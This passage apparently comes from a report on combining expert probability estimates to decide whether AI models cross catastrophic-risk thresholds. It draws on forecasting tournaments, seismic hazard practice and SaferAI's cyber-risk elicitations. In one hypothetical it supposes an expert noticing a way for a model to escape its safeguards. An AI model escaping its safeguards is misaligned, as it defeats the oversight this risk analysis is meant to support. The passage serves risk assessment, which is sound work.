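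Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to answer each seed question honestly. The guarantee of honesty applies only over a long run of questions, and ten is not many. One alternative is to score every answer separately and add up the scores. Cooke objects to this with an example of two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts. When the first gives a 5% chance of rain, it rains 5% of the time, and so on up to 95%. The second uses the same probabilities equally often, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard score for individual forecasts puts the second forecaster ahead, by 0.835 to 0.665, even though the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But the second forecaster would be more useful to someone deciding whether to plan for rain, so the example also shows that calibration doesn't measure the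 ability to tell one case from another.

Another worry is that very few people may decide the answer. In 12 of the 33 studies, the optimised pool had the same scores as the panel's single best expert, as happens when one person gets all the weight. One of those panels had 21 members. Removing one seed question out of ten can change the pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three, so the choice of that person may depend partly on luck.

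### The 2022 tournament and what happened next

The nearest thing to such a test for forecasters of AI risk began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about short-term world events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% among AI experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

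By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether one group deserved more trust. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were nearly equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

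The groups did differ on AI. Four of the questions were about scores on three standard tests of language models and about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
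| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts were less surprised by all four results. These results aren't independent, because AI that improves faster than expected will tend to beat expectations on all four. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence might amount to a single surprise, with a ratio of perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. A scoring rule that treats related seed questions as independent, as the classical model's does, would greatly overstate how strongly the results favour the experts.

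Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. The superforecasters expected devices to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore probably have changed the pooled risk estimates very little, unless nearly all the weight went to one or two people. In that case, the result would have depended on those people's beliefs about extinction.

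More recent forecasts of AI progress have had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. A regulator that weighted experts by that record would give a lot of influence to the heads of the companies it regulates.

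### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now among the most accurate forecasters available, and they could answer thousands of seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and current events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

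Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. In *Not So Fast*, the company also asked whether the best systems were forecasting or just copying the prediction-market prices they were given. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had beaten the market price by more than luck could explain.

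A comparison with up-to-date human forecasts gives a result similar to the institute's. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, with the last gap far too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. Selecting forecasters for accuracy can therefore help a great deal when there are many questions that resolve quickly.

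It isn't clear how far this skill extends to AI risk. Estimating what a model will do if a company releases it is a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is also trying out causal forecasts in a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, but they can't do the same with the release of a dangerous model.

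AI systems also seem to underestimate AI progress, as humans do, so adding them to a panel wouldn't correct the error. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

### Seed questions for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

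For capabilities, good seed questions are fairly easy to find. An analyst could ask what score a new model will get on a test nobody has run yet, or what share of novices will complete a step of a simulated attack with its help. The answers arrive within weeks or months, and the questions closely resemble the one a company must answer about its capability threshold. The analyst would still have to vary the questions enough that one general surprise about AI progress didn't determine every expert's score.

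For catastrophes, the choice of seed questions can determine which experts get the most weight. Someone estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction needs to know about AI, weapons, epidemics and how governments behave in a crisis. The tournament's AI questions would have favoured the AI experts, while its questions on green technology would have favoured the superforecasters. Weighting the two groups' median estimates for extinction by AI equally gives 1.7%. Giving all the weight to the AI experts would raise this to 3%, and giving it all to the superforecasters would lower it to 0.4%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters on AI tests and see what they believe about other topics, but the tournament gives little reason to think that those forecasters will be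 right about extinction.

Seed questions may favour experts with the wrong temperament for judging catastrophic risk. The tournament's no-change formula did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Experts who habitually expect nothing dramatic will do well on questions like these, and will also give a low probability to catastrophe. They would have earned their good record in years without a catastrophe.

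The classical model's scores also contain very little information about extremes. With ten seed questions, even a perfectly calibrated expert should expect an average of only 0.5 true values above their 95th percentiles. A true value just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher. An expert could therefore have an excellent calibration score and still have no idea what happens one time in 10,000.

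Scoring experts on whether the catastrophe happens would take far too long to distinguish them. Suppose one expert puts its yearly probability at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100, and they start with equal weights. After ten years without a catastrophe, the more optimistic expert would have only about 52% of the weight. It would take about 250 such years to favour the optimist by 10 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the pessimist by the same amount, but too late to be useful.

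Performance weighting can therefore discard the few people who are right about the tail. In the panel where four experts said one in 10,000 and the fifth said one in 100, equal weights gave about one in 480. If the fifth expert does badly enough on the seed questions to fall below the cut-off, the estimate drops to one in 10,000. Excluding the expert helps if they are generally careless, but it is a serious mistake if they overestimated the speed of AI progress on the seed questions yet correctly noticed a way for a model to escape its safeguards.

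One possible remedy is to set the cut-off so low that every expert keeps some weight. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk who has run many of these studies, prefers this approach, and Cooke says it has worked well although it doesn't really fit the theory. But it gives a dissenter little protection when the best calibration score on a panel is hundreds of thousands of times the worst. In the panel of five, giving the dissenter a weight of one in 100,000 would leave the estimate at almost exactly one in 10,000.

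A regulator can learn something about every expert on a panel from their scores on seed questions. If half the true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, there is little reason to trust that expert's estimate of a disaster's probability, whether it is below one in a million or close to certain. But a specific argument about how the disaster could happen may still be right even if the expert making it scored poorly. A company that uses performance weights for a catastrophic risk should publish the weighted result, the equal-weight result, and the estimates and reasons of anyone excluded by the cut-off.

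## When does the method decide whether a threshold is crossed?

A company that pools its experts' answers in several ways may find that some results cross its risk threshold and others don't. Suppose the threshold is a yearly catastrophe probability of 0.001, or one in 1,000, and five experts give 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.1. Four of them put the risk below the threshold, and the fifth puts it at 100 times the threshold.

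| Method | Result | Above 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.020 | Yes |
| Median | 0.0001 | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.00014 | No |
| Mean without the fifth expert | 0.00015 | No |
| Mean, fifth expert at 1%, the others sharing 99% equally | 0.00115 | Yes |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. With probabilities this small, it is almost the same as the equal-weight logarithmic pool.

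### What each method does with the fifth expert

The median would stay at 0.0001 even if the fourth and fifth experts were both certain of a catastrophe. A yearly probability of 0.1 means a 65% chance of catastrophe within ten years, but a regulator who saw only the median would not know that anyone on the panel believed this.

The fifth expert has only a weak effect on the geometric mean. The logarithmic pool would reach 0.001 only if that expert put the probability above 99.95%. A confident optimist has far more influence. If the first expert put the probability at one in a trillion, the geometric mean would fall to 0.000009.

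The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 99.4% of the mean, which would still be 0.020 if the other four had all said zero. To bring the mean below the threshold, the company would have to recruit 107 more experts who all said 0.0001.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. If the fifth expert has a one in five chance of being right, the catastrophe has a probability of at least 0.02 and the company should act on it. But the "one in five" comes from the size of the panel, not from any evidence about the fifth expert's argument.

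A SSHAC team would try to base the fifth expert's weight on evidence. The mean crosses the threshold if that weight is above about 0.85%. The mean is 0.00115 at a weight of 1% and 0.00095 at 0.8%. Evidence is unlikely to be precise enough to justify one of those weights over the other, so the team's judgement would decide whether the threshold is crossed. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that experts often judge models only in words, and that the number an analyst assigns to each level of confidence is partly arbitrary.

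Under the NRC's current rule against token weights, the team might also find the fifth expert's view indefensible and remove it, which would lower the mean to 0.00015. The team would then have decided whether the threshold is crossed before the regulator saw any figure. Keeping the full range of defensible views therefore gives a lot of power to whoever decides which views are defensible.

Before choosing a formula, the company should ask the fifth expert to explain the estimate. The expert may know about a danger that the others have missed, or may have misread the question. If the expert meant a 10% chance over a century, for example, the yearly figure is about 0.00105 and the panel's mean falls to 0.00033.

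### Combining steps or combining conclusions

The stage at which an analyst combines experts' answers can matter as much as the formula used. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps. One expert gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.09. If the analyst averages their answers at each step, each step gets 0.5 and the catastrophe gets 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the analyst would report that the risk was too high, although both experts put it below the threshold.

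If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the two steps and a bar marks an average over the experts, then

$$\overline{pq} = \bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

The covariance is positive when experts who give high figures for one step also give high figures for the other, and negative when they give low figures for the other. Here it is −0.16 (0.09 minus 0.25). When one expert gave each of two safeguards a 10% chance of failing and another gave each a 50% chance, it was +0.04, so averaging at each step understated the risk. An analyst who averages each step separately therefore can't assume that any error will overstate the risk.

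Averaging at each step is sometimes reasonable. It assumes that knowing which expert is right about one step tells us nothing about who is right about the other. There are then four equally likely cases, with overall probabilities of 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.25. The method could suit a panel in which one expert knows about software and the other about power grids, although using each expert only for the step he or she understands would be better still. It doesn't suit a panel whose members differ because some are generally more pessimistic than others.

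The same choice arises when a company turns a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Each expert has a curve that shows how risk rises with capability. Seismologists have a similar set of hazard curves. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva explain in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* that seismologists can fix the strength of shaking and compare the frequencies, or fix the frequency and compare the strengths. Marzocchi and colleagues are more interested in the frequencies, partly because it is easier to design a test for them.

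For a capability threshold, it can matter a great deal whether a company averages experts' capability levels or their risk estimates. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.001, and two experts agree that each extra level on some capability scale multiplies the risk by ten. One thinks the risk reaches 0.001 at level 4, and the other at level 8. If the company averages the levels, it sets its capability threshold at 6. But at level 6 the first expert puts the risk at 0.1 and the second at 0.00001, so their average is about 0.05, or 50 times the risk threshold. If the company averages the risks instead, it has to set the capability threshold at about 4.3.

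### The mean or a percentile?

Even when a study produces a full distribution, someone still has to choose which number from it to compare with the threshold. Seismologists have argued about this choice since 2005, and *Logic trees*, part of the manual for the earthquake hazard program OpenQuake, still describes the debate as intense.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single number should always use the mean, because it fits modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. In cost-benefit analysis, if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a mean yearly probability of 0.02 implies an expected loss of $20 billion a year, whatever the shape of the distribution. Someone who used the five-expert panel's median would budget for $100 million. Roger Musson also argued for the mean over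 fractiles, another name for percentiles, in *Against fractiles* (2005).

Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer defended percentiles in the same year. Zanetti reports that people who use percentiles usually choose the 85th or 90th. A percentile lets a regulator state openly how cautious it wants to be. A regulator that uses the 85th accepts that 15% of the weight is on higher hazards.

The mean also implies a level of caution, but nobody chooses it. The wider a lognormal distribution is, the higher the percentile at which its mean falls. With DOE's figures for the two 1980s studies, the mean would be at about the 73rd percentile for EPRI and the 88th for Livermore. A regulator who switched from the 85th percentile to the mean would become less cautious about sites with a spread like EPRI's and more cautious about sites with a spread like Livermore's. In the five-expert panel, when the fifth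 expert has a weight of 1%, the mean is higher than 99% of the distribution. The 95th percentile is only 0.0005, so even a rule that cautious would miss a risk that the mean reflects.

With equal weights, small changes in the chosen percentile can also determine whether the threshold is crossed. The panel's 75th percentile is 0.0005 and its 85th is 0.1.

Some engineers consider it an advantage that the mean rises with disagreement, and O'Donnell, Stewart and Milner (2024) give this as part of the reason for choosing the mean in *Relative contributions of different sources of epistemic uncertainty on seismic hazard*. But a high percentile can give a plant's owner more reason to pay for research. *Impact Site Response Epistemic Uncertainty Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Framework*, a paper from the engineering company Bechtel, reports that extra data about a site can lower the estimated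 shaking at the 84th percentile, and that current rules, which use the mean, don't capture this benefit. For example, if the shaking estimates are lognormal and research cuts the standard deviation of their logarithms from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing the median, the 84th percentile falls by 22% and the mean by only 9%.

### Chance, ignorance and the unknown coin

The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of the original SSHAC report, identifies a deeper problem with percentiles, which is that they depend on where the model draws the line between chance and ignorance. An analyst can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region, or as coming from an unknown number of faults in unknown places. The mean hazard is about the same either way, but the second model counts much more of the uncertainty as ignorance, so all the percentiles change,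 including the median.

An AI company could run into the same problem. Suppose an analyst thinks that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model has a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the flaw as a matter of chance, the yearly probability is 0.002, and so is every percentile. If the analyst treats it as an unknown fact about this particular model, they assign 90% weight to a yearly probability of zero and 10% to 0.02. The mean is still 0.002, but the median is zero and the 95th percentile is 0.02. The median is therefore above a threshold of 0.001 under the first description and below it under the second, although the analyst's beliefs are the same.

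Marzocchi and colleagues still prefer the full distribution, and they use an example with coins to explain why. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before each toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But earthquake hazard is more like a single unknown coin that the same boy tosses repeatedly. Its long-run frequency is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, so it can't be 54%. On this view the mean is not the true hazard, and testing a hazard model by its mean alone may lead someone to reject a good model.

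Bommer and Scherbaum also think the mean's defenders misuse the logic tree. A weighted average follows from the laws of probability only if the branches don't overlap and together cover every possibility. They doubt that the branches of a real tree meet either condition. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, add that trying to meet one condition makes the other harder to meet, since extra branches make double-counting more likely and fewer branches make gaps more likely. If the three lowest estimates on the five-expert panel all came from the same research paper, an analyst might merge them into one, which would raise the panel's mean from 0.020 to 0.034.

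Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is an obstacle only if a branch is taken to represent a model as true. Its weight can instead be the probability that the model is the one to use. No model then has to be exactly right, but this doesn't help if several branches are really the same model or if the best model is missing.

For a single decision about a single event, the stronger argument is for using the mean. Someone who has to bet on one toss of the unknown coin should treat heads as 54% likely, whether or not a new coin is drawn each time. The National Academies panel similarly argues that a rational person would bet on a coin that has landed but is still covered exactly as they would have before the toss, even though the uncertainty now comes from ignorance rather than chance.

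The mean yearly probability alone is not enough to calculate the risk over many years. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe were 0.020, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 64%. But if one of the five experts is right and we don't know which, the 50-year chance is 99% on the fifth expert's figure and between 0.005% and 2.5% on the others', for an average of about 21%. An analyst who compounds the yearly mean will get an answer three times too high.

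The mean can also be the wrong guide when it is likely to change. The National Academies panel cites work by Daniele Veneziano showing that decisions should rest on today's mean alone if it will stay the same for the life of a project. If new evidence may change the mean, the decision should allow for that, because strengthening a finished plant after the estimate rises costs far more than the owner gains if the estimate falls. On the five-expert panel, research that settled whether the fifth expert was right would move the mean from 0.020 to either 0.1 or 0.00015. If it rose to 0.1, a company could withdraw a model offered only through its own servers, but not one it had let people download.

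The National Academies panel suggests giving the decision-maker each expert's mean hazard to show how far opinion might move. These figures don't depend on where anyone draws the line between chance and ignorance. For the five-expert panel, the list would show that four experts would allow the activity and one would stop it, which is much more informative than the single figure 0.020. The National Academies panel admits that the list is an imperfect substitute for a forecast of future opinion, since using it assumes that new evidence will prove one of the present experts right. Some decision rules use such a list directly and need no pooled number.

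### What nuclear regulators use

US nuclear regulation uses the mean. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) sets a target of one in 100,000 for the mean yearly probability that an earthquake will start to significantly deform a plant's important structures. This is a stricter test than failure, because a structure can deform a good deal before it fails. The document is guidance, so a company can use another method if it can justify the choice.

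An older NRC guide used medians to set its reference probability. For each of 29 sites in the central and eastern United States, most of them with fairly recent designs, analysts calculated the median probability that earthquake shaking would exceed what the plant was designed for. The NRC then used the median of those 29 figures.

A threshold can use either the mean or the median, provided that the estimate uses the same one. If a site's median hazard is one in 100,000, its mean would be about two in 100,000 with a spread like EPRI's and 15 in 100,000 with a spread like Livermore's. A threshold derived from medians would therefore be far too strict if a regulator compared it with means, and the reverse mismatch would be far too lax. An AI company that sets a limit of "one in 1,000 a year" without naming a statistic could choose one after seeing the results.

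The NRC presented its 2018 SSHAC guidelines as an acceptable way to carry out the hazard analysis that the 2007 guide calls for. In practice, a SSHAC team spends years representing the range of defensible views, but the views are still pooled, because the regulator compares the mean of that range with its target. The range still matters because it determines the mean and lets reviewers see which models account for it.

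Other regulators and designers use more of the distribution. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, asks for the mean and at least the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles, partly because later safety analyses need the whole distribution. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) states that designers of critical infrastructure may use the mean or the 84th percentile. However, a textbook that Zanetti quotes calls the mean "the nearly universal choice" for summarising results.

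Under either rule, a distribution that is too wide can make a plant needlessly expensive, and one that is too narrow can make it unsafe. In 1992 the engineer Allin Cornell proposed that when a study's spread is poorly established, the analyst should keep its median and multiply it by a mean-to-median ratio taken from better studies. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas collected thirty studies that could serve as a benchmark, although they warn that teams might anchor on them. An AI company checking the width of its panel's distribution would have no comparable collection.

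Agreeing on a statistic doesn't settle how strict the threshold should be. In 2025 the US nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a graded approach to seismic analysis for power plants. NRC staff compared it with engineering standards that set the strictest target, one in 100,000 a year, for facilities where an uncontained accident could expose someone to more than 100 rem of radiation. The industry's proposal would have reserved that target for doses above 500 rem. The staff objected that the industry had given no technical basis for the doses it chose, and insisted that every SSHAC study must still show that it has captured the center, body and range of defensible interpretations.

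### When the methods agree

The mean, the median, the geometric mean and every percentile lie between the lowest and the highest answer, whatever weights the experts get. If the whole spread is on one side of the threshold, all these methods put the result on that side too. If the fifth expert had said 0.0009 instead of 0.1, the answers would still differ by a factor of 900, but the mean would be 0.0003 and no weighting could raise the result to the threshold of 0.001. And if every expert put the risk above the threshold, a company couldn't get below it by changing the weights or removing people from the panel.

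A company can therefore check whether its choice of method matters by comparing the highest and lowest answers with the threshold. If they fall on opposite sides, it can recalculate the result, leaving out one expert at a time. On the original panel, removing any of the first four experts leaves the mean at about 0.025. Only removing the fifth brings it below the threshold, so the company most needs to examine that expert's reasoning.

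Two practices can change the result even when every expert is on the same side of the threshold. The first is pooling the experts' estimates for each step of an attack separately, which turned two overall estimates of 0.09 into 0.25. The second is extremizing. If all five experts said 0.002, twice the threshold, every ordinary average would also be 0.002. An analyst who then raised the odds to the power of 1.5 would get 0.00009 and report a risk far below the threshold, although all five experts had put it above.

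## How do current AI risk studies gather and combine expert estimates?

Most AI risk studies have used Delphi or a shorter variant, IDEA, but their questions to experts differ a great deal. Some questions are about a single step of a cyberattack, and others are directly about the probability of a catastrophe.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

AI benchmark scores don't measure how much harm to expect. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to translate such scores into risk estimates. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran the work as a pilot study. In its scenario, a criminal group sends targeted fraudulent emails to staff at a large American company, gets into the company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. The pilot covered only the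 malware step. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that such a group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest puzzle a language model could solve, and to estimate the chance that criminals with full access to that model would succeed in creating the malware. The five answers are points on a curve, so when a new model appears, an analyst can find the hardest puzzle it solves and read off the matching probability.

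Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, but only nine took part, and two of those had to leave halfway through. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Five people's revised answers are available for every puzzle:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
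| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

The two groups held separate discussions and interpreted the puzzles differently. Group A thought that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware development, which involves many connected problems. On the hardest puzzle, the mean was 58%, 12 points away from the nearest expert's answer.

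Discussion brought Group A's estimates closer together but moved the two groups further apart. For the fourth puzzle, Group A's first answers were 55%, 40% and 60%, and the expert at 40% then moved to 55%. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported about 72% or 38% for the hardest puzzle, and either figure would have looked like a consensus. The four Swiss earthquake teams showed the same problem with relying on a single team.

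Discussion also seems to have cleared up some misunderstandings. One expert, who did not answer the later questions, first gave 75% for the seven-minute puzzle and lowered this to 30% after hearing from the others. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore have been about what the question meant.

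Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the means and published it with a confidence band, which is wide at the upper end largely because the groups diverged. They also published each group's curve and every expert's answers, so readers can easily see the disagreement. They concluded that more hacking puzzles would not resolve it, since the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as comparing people with and without a model's help.

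### From one answer to a total

An analyst turns the malware estimate into a risk estimate by multiplying it by the other factors in the scenario. Suppose attacks of this kind cost $100 million a year without AI, and AI changes only the success rate of the malware step. An expert who thinks AI would raise that rate from 25% to 38% expects the yearly cost to rise to $152 million. At 70% the cost would be $280 million, and at 75%, $300 million.

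The five experts' estimates of the added cost for the hardest puzzle are therefore $52 million, $52 million, $180 million, $180 million and $200 million. The mean ($133 million) and the median ($180 million) would both exceed a risk threshold of $100 million of added harm a year, although two of the five experts put the harm at about half that. If only one of Group A's experts had stayed to the end, and that expert had said 70%, the mean would have been about $95 million, which is below the threshold.

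The pilot stopped at the malware step. In the six-step method that SaferAI developed from it, Murray and colleagues estimate the whole yearly harm of a scenario as

$$R = N \times F \times \prod_i p_i \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *F* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *pᵢ* is the probability that step *i* succeeds if the earlier steps have, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. The researchers choose the scenarios, break each one into these factors, estimate the factors without AI, and choose benchmarks. They then ask experts how each factor would change at different benchmark levels, and combine the answers by simulation.

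For every factor, each expert gives the range and best guess that IDEA asks for, and a level of confidence in the range. The researchers summarise the first round for discussion using the median, so that one extreme answer doesn't dominate. After the second round, they carry forward each expert's full distribution instead of the median.

To do this, they fit a curve to each expert's answers, treating the best guess as the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the curve has a lower limit *a*, an upper limit *b* and a most likely value *m*, and its mean is

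$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If an expert's best guess is 200 attackers and the fitted limits are 100 and 900, the mean is 300. An expert who sees a small chance of a much worse outcome therefore raises the mean without changing their best guess.

The computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies them to get a yearly harm. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution that is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' conclusions about the whole scenario. Because each run uses only one expert's views, the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every step are never mixed with those of a more optimistic expert. For the two experts who disagreed about each step but agreed on an overall probability of 0.09, this method would have given 0.09, whereas averaging step by step gave 0.25.

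The simulation doesn't link the success rate to the number of attackers, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. The experts' ranges describe only their uncertainty about averages, so the simulation also leaves out how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. The researchers think this probably understates total damage when a few attacks cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

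### Nine cyber scenarios and one human panel

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the human panel, and nine accepted. The panel worked on only one scenario, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Some factors used Cybench and others BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid researchers to find.

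The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. This may partly be because probabilities, unlike the number of attackers, can't exceed 1. One expert apparently ignored the figure without AI and gave an AI-assisted figure three times lower. For one factor, another expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

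Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They consider a high correlation reasonable if everyone has the same information, because disagreement should then make people less sure. But the correlation is a poor test of an expert who knows something the others don't. They also acknowledge that the whole panel could be far from the truth.

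The panel's final distribution had such a long upper tail that more than three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of the panel. The AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The researchers do not recommend using the exact figures to make decisions.

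### Language models as stand-in experts

The simulated panel had five invented cybersecurity specialists, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was an experienced "red team" operator, someone companies hire to attack their own systems. Each specialist analysed a benchmark task, considered a low and a high estimate, criticised its own reasoning and gave a final answer. There was no second round because early trials suggested that it made little difference.

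On the scenario that humans had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies its three quantities, lowering two of them by 70% lowers the total by 91%. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

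The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their uncertainty didn't grow consistently with AI capability, whereas the humans' did. Murray and colleagues report that simulated experts in earlier tests closely matched only one of two human groups, and they describe those in the later study as consistent with the more conservative humans. In the pilot, a simulated panel like this might have reproduced Group B's view and missed Group A's. Five simulated experts played by one model probably share most of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

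The simulated experts' narrow ranges also help explain why AI appeared to reduce the harm in two scenarios. Suppose that without AI a quantity has a best guess of 10 and limits of 5 and 100, so its mean is about 24. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 but gives limits of 8 and 20, the mean falls to about 13 because the upper limit is so much lower. The simulated experts also argued that current AI tools would cause "operational friction" for skilled attackers. This argument may have come partly from the prompt, since the method's published instructions told them to account for "real-world friction" from AI errors.

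The researchers also checked whether the simulated experts' estimates changed when they described the same AI systems using scores from a different benchmark. The two sets of estimates of how much AI helped were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the method is consistent, but not that its estimates are correct.

The main safeguard was a cybersecurity expert who reviewed all of the simulated estimates for implausible values. In a separate test of such reviews, Murray and colleagues warned the reviewer that some values might be false, then secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario without AI. The reviewer objected to all three, but sometimes stayed too close to the altered values. The reviewer suggested 60% for a probability that had been raised from 50% to 85%, and described another that had been raised from 70% to 90% as only "a little high".

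Simulated experts are useful for a cheap first pass to identify which factors matter most and where human experts should spend their time. They are a poor way to find the range of defensible opinion, because a company that relied on them could report a narrow range simply because it had asked the same system five times.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

The largest of these studies covered much broader questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited experts through invitations, colleagues and a public form. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

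For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risk and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The researchers then combined the experts' distributions in a linear pool, an average that gave each expert equal weight.

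| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
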